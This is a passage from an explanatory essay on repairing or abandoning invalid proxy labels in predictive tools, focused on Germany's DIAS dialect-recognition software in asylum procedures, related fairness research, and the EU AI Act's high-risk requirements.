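Allegheny County had a milder version of this problem. Before introducing the tool, it did not investigate 52% of the reports it received, so it could not see whether an investigation would have led to removal. But 53% of the children in those reports were the subject of another report within two years, and the county investigated some of them the second time. This gave the developers a partial view of the missing outcomes, and their models had good early results.

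Refused asylum seekers who return home, suffer persecution and apply again could provide similar evidence. They would reveal some wrongful refusals, but only among people who managed to escape a second time.

Researchers could also simulate applicants, assign each one a known risk, and check whether a method recovers it. This can expose a method that fails even under ideal conditions. But Guerdan and colleagues warn that success in a simulation can make researchers overconfident if the real world works differently, and nobody knows how closely simulated applicants resemble real ones.

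A panel of experienced judges could decide old cases again without seeing the original decisions. Their agreement would show how consistently experts assess the same file, but they could agree and still be wrong if they all relied on the same outdated report about the country.

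## Can an invalid proxy be repaired, or must the question change?

Most methods of repairing an invalid proxy require some information about the real target Y\*, which developers usually lacked when they chose the proxy. The methods differ in how much information they require and what they achieve.

### A closer label, or several labels

The simplest repair is to train on an outcome closer to the question, as researchers did when they replaced health costs with chronic conditions. This works if somebody has recorded that outcome for enough people and the inputs contain enough information to predict it.

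For DIAS, confirmed nationality would be the closer label. A program trained on it could learn that many Syrians from near the Iraqi border sound Iraqi. But it still couldn't tell apart the two Hazara neighbours from Quetta, who speak identically but have different nationalities.

In the worked example of 10,000 people who say they are Syrian, most claims are true among both Levantine speakers and everyone else. A classifier trained on confirmed nationalities, with dialect as its only input, would therefore label everyone "Syrian" and never contradict a claim. This would be the correct result if dialect were the only evidence.

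Combining several labels helps when they are wrong about different people. Suppose three labels are each right for 80% of people. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right for about 90%. If all three are wrong about the same people, the majority is still right for only 80%, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. Dialect and knowledge of local schools have this problem as signs of nationality, because both depend on where a person grew up.

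Someone also has to decide how much each label counts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging sales staff by their number of sales, which leaves out how they treat customers and colleagues. An employer could add a politeness rating, but no dataset can show how to weigh it against sales.

### Correcting for the label's error

A developer who can't replace a label may be able to model its errors. In the earlier example of two towns, police arrested half of the reoffenders in the first town and a quarter in the second. Dividing the arrest rates of 20% and 10% by these fractions gives the correct reoffending rate, 40%, for both. But a developer who thought police in the second town arrested a third of reoffenders would get 30% there.

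The same method could estimate how many asylum claims are false. In the worked example, reports contradict 29.6% of genuine Syrians, 54.5% of false claimants and 32.1% of everyone. The share of false claims must therefore be

(32.1 − 29.6) / (54.5 − 29.6) = 10%

This relies on knowing that 80% of genuine Syrians speak Levantine Arabic. A small mistake about that number has a large effect:

| Assumed share of genuine Syrians who speak Levantine | Estimated share of false claims |
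|---|---|
| 75% | Impossible (honest claims alone would cause more contradictions than occurred) |
| 80% (correct) | 10% |
| 85% | 23% |

Even the correct estimate describes only the group, and an officer would still not know which claims were false.

### Leaving out inputs

Information about policing can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed. They also worked out a condition under which a developer should leave an input out. Call the input V and the other inputs X. If the model's prediction is linear in V, leaving V out gives predictions of Y\* that are at least as good whenever

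sign of Cov(Y, V | X) = − sign of Cov(Y\*, V | X)

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The condition means that among people with the same X, a higher V tends to go with more of the recorded outcome but less of the real one.

A developer can calculate the left side from the training data, but not the right side, which contains Y\*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording Y\* for a small sample or, where that is impossible, trying a range of assumptions about it. They took the second approach with 25,918 felony cases from an American county, using real arrests and simulated offending. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, but hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers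 could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

A synthetic version of the data from the health cost study included a measure of Y\*. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, and another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

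So a developer can sometimes improve a tool without changing its label. This is most useful when Y\* is available only for a sample too small to train on, since a developer with enough data on chronic illness could train the tool to predict illness directly. It would do little for DIAS, which needs accent to recognise a dialect, because accent is also what misleads officers about nationality.

### Predicting from experts' criteria

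A developer can also decide which inputs to keep. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Ordinary embeddings capture all kinds of patterns in the text, while a rubric embedding contains only scores on criteria that experts consider relevant.

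Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with some random noise. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, trained models on the biased labels, and "admitted" the 20% of applicants each model ranked highest.

With the officers' help, the researchers defined 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation. A language model extracted these from the files. The researchers also tried removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender before making ordinary embeddings, but a model could still often infer an applicant's gender:

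| Representation of the application | AUC for predicting gender |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.996 |
| Ordinary embeddings, signs of gender removed | 0.813 |
| Rubric embeddings | 0.617 |

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues compared predictions for male and female versions of the same application. With ordinary embeddings, the biased labels should widen the gap by 2b × 0.91, where 0.91 is the difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. At b = 2.5 this is about 4.6 points, and the model admitted almost no women. The rubric models had virtually no gap, and the classes they admitted were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

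Ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better than rubric embeddings did but predicted the original scores worse, so a developer with only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong model.

The criteria are partly a new proxy, because they represent what the experts believe matters. The experiment could not fully test those beliefs, because the researchers based the rubric on the same scoring guide that officers had used to produce the "true" scores. The rubric was therefore likely to contain whatever those scores depended on. The researchers also checked the models against first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric models again selected better students than ordinary embeddings did. The grades are more independent evidence, but they cover only applicants who had been admitted and enrolled.

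Rubric models still learn from the biased label. When the researchers changed the labels to favour business, economics and engineering graduates, the rubric models learned that preference because the rubric included an applicant's subject. The models still treated male and female versions alike. But as the labels favoured these graduates more strongly, the original scores of the students the rubric models selected fell below those of students selected with ordinary embeddings.

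The method therefore works best against a bias based on something the rubric leaves out. A model of past asylum decisions could leave out the deciding country, which would make it harder for the model to learn the difference between Greek and French practice. But if officers had often treated an unexpected dialect as a sign of lying, and "speaks the expected dialect" were a criterion, the model would learn to do the same.

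### Making a smaller claim

An authority can also keep the label but conclude less from it. BAMF could report only the dialect and stop recording whether it supports the applicant's account. Officers might still compare the two themselves, so they would also need to know when a dialect can't settle the question.

The software could report "cannot tell" when the two highest percentages are close. This would deal with uncertainty about dialect but not about nationality. The woman from the Syrian town on the Euphrates might get 95% for Iraqi Arabic, and the software would be right about her dialect. The rule therefore also has to depend on the nationality claimed. If someone says she is Syrian, an Iraqi result should count as "cannot tell", because people speak that way on both sides of the border.

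Suppose that in the worked example, 1,200 of the 1,800 genuine Syrians who don't speak Levantine Arabic speak Iraqi Arabic, as do 100 of the 500 false claimants who don't speak Levantine Arabic. With a perfect dialect classifier, this rule would reduce wrong contradictions from 1,800 to 600, but also correct ones from 500 to 400. The share of contradictions that are right would rise from 22% to 40%.

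A report could also state how much it should change an officer's estimate that a claim is false. With the imperfect software in that example, a report contradicting the claim is about 1.8 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is genuine. Such a report should raise the officer's estimate from 10% to 17%, while a supporting report should lower it from 10% to 7%. These numbers would be harder to misread than "85% Gulf Arabic", but BAMF could not calculate them without knowing how many people of each nationality speak each dialect.

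DIAS might be most suitable for choosing an interpreter, because the question is then close to which dialect the applicant speaks. A Syrian woman who grew up in Cairo probably needs someone who understands Egyptian Arabic, even though she is Syrian. If the software is wrong, she and the interpreter will probably notice within minutes, and the office can find someone else.

The benefit would be modest, since staff can often ask applicants which language they prefer, and an interpreter is already there to explain the test. BAMF would also have to keep the result out of the case file so that officers could not use it to check the applicant's story.

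### Does a human decision-maker correct the proxy?

An officer can correct for an invalid proxy if they have other evidence about the real question and know when the proxy is likely to fail. But if the applicant has no documents and the officer knows little about migration in the region, the classifier's report may seem more reliable than anything else in the file.

Doctors barely corrected the cost-based health scores, while supervisors in Allegheny County often overrode their tool. These overrides show that the supervisors did not follow the tool blindly, but not that their changes were right.

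Besides automation bias, Verfassungsblog warns of "selective adherence", which generally means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits one's own expectations. An officer who already doubts an applicant might take a DIAS result seriously if it contradicts the applicant's account and dismiss it if it supports the account. Nobody has published data on how often automation bias or selective adherence occurs with DIAS.

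Guerdan and colleagues re-examined earlier laboratory experiments on how people use such tools and found that only a small fraction looked at factors related to a mismatch between the label and the real target. Researchers usually measure the quality of decisions against the recorded label. If that label were health costs, they would mark a doctor wrong for giving priority to a very sick patient with low bills, and right for following the tool. They could therefore mistake reliance on a bad proxy for good judgement.

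### The case for abandoning the prediction

Wang and colleagues think developers often should not make these predictions at all. They are writing about "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County tool.

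"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight cases for seven flaws and finds at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case. One flaw is a mismatch between the label and the real target. Others are that a decision can change the predicted outcome, that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that people often cannot contest the decision.

They argue that fixing these flaws would remove much of what makes prediction attractive. For example, an authority could explain each score and review every complaint properly, but this would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Measuring how decisions affect people can require experiments that take years. They therefore want to require developers to justify a tool before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it causes harm.

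The evidence supports this shift better than it supports a general ban. The researchers chose the eight cases partly for their serious consequences, and some of the evidence comes from similar tools or from the researchers' own analysis. They accept that low-stakes uses, such as predicting who might want a holiday advert, need less justification.

A model that predicted persecution after return would clearly fall within their definition, and the case against it is very strong because its developers would lack the outcome data they needed and a mistake could lead to someone's death. DIAS falls outside the definition because a dialect is not a future event, and software can recognise dialects fairly well. But some of the objections still apply to DIAS. For example, BAMF keeps its test pictures secret so that applicants can't prepare for them, which also makes the test harder for outsiders to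 examine.

The best reply is that people rely on poor proxies too. If BAMF stopped using DIAS, officers might give more weight to an applicant's knowledge of local towns or to an interpreter's impression of their accent. Both can mislead officers about the same displaced families. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws unfixed or cause other serious harm.

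A fair test therefore compares the tool with whatever would replace it, and the tool won't always do better. In research that Wang and colleagues cite, COMPAS had access to 137 pieces of information but was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did almost as well.

DIAS reportedly identifies dialects more accurately than human experts, but BAMF could also interview applicants without using any language report. In the worked example, believing everyone's stated nationality gave more correct answers than following the software. Real officers don't follow either rule, so a useful study would compare their decisions with and without language reports for people whose nationality is confirmed. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly recommends studying decision systems as interventions instead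 of concentrating on how accurately they predict.

Some alternatives Wang and colleagues suggest would not suit asylum. A lottery among qualified applicants can be a fair way to allocate university places, but a refugee's right to protection doesn't depend on how many places are available. Simple published categories are more promising. Treating all Afghan women as being at risk, for example, requires no prediction about an individual.

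### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not ban tools like DIAS but sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that analyses recorded speech to indicate a likely country or region of origin, for use in examining an asylum claim, which closely matches what DIAS does.

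BAMF's argument that officers make the final decision would not change this. The European Commission says that classification depends on a system's intended purpose and that a provider cannot avoid it simply by requiring human involvement. The draft allows exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as transcribing an interview. A program used only to choose interpreters might qualify, but the draft does not discuss that case.

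These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers migration.

Older systems may have longer to comply, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must do so by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. BAMF has used DIAS since 2017, so the later date could apply unless BAMF significantly changes the software's design after the new rules take effect.

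Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations and remain aware of automation bias. For DIAS, this would presumably require training that BAMF staff do not currently receive.

Article 10 comes closest to regulating the choice of label. Developers must examine their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent, and the data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose. But the article does not expressly require them to test a label against the real target. BAMF might argue that its labels represent dialects and that it has measured how accurately the system identifies them. If the intended purpose is to indicate where an applicant comes from, however, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the dialect labels indicate origin.
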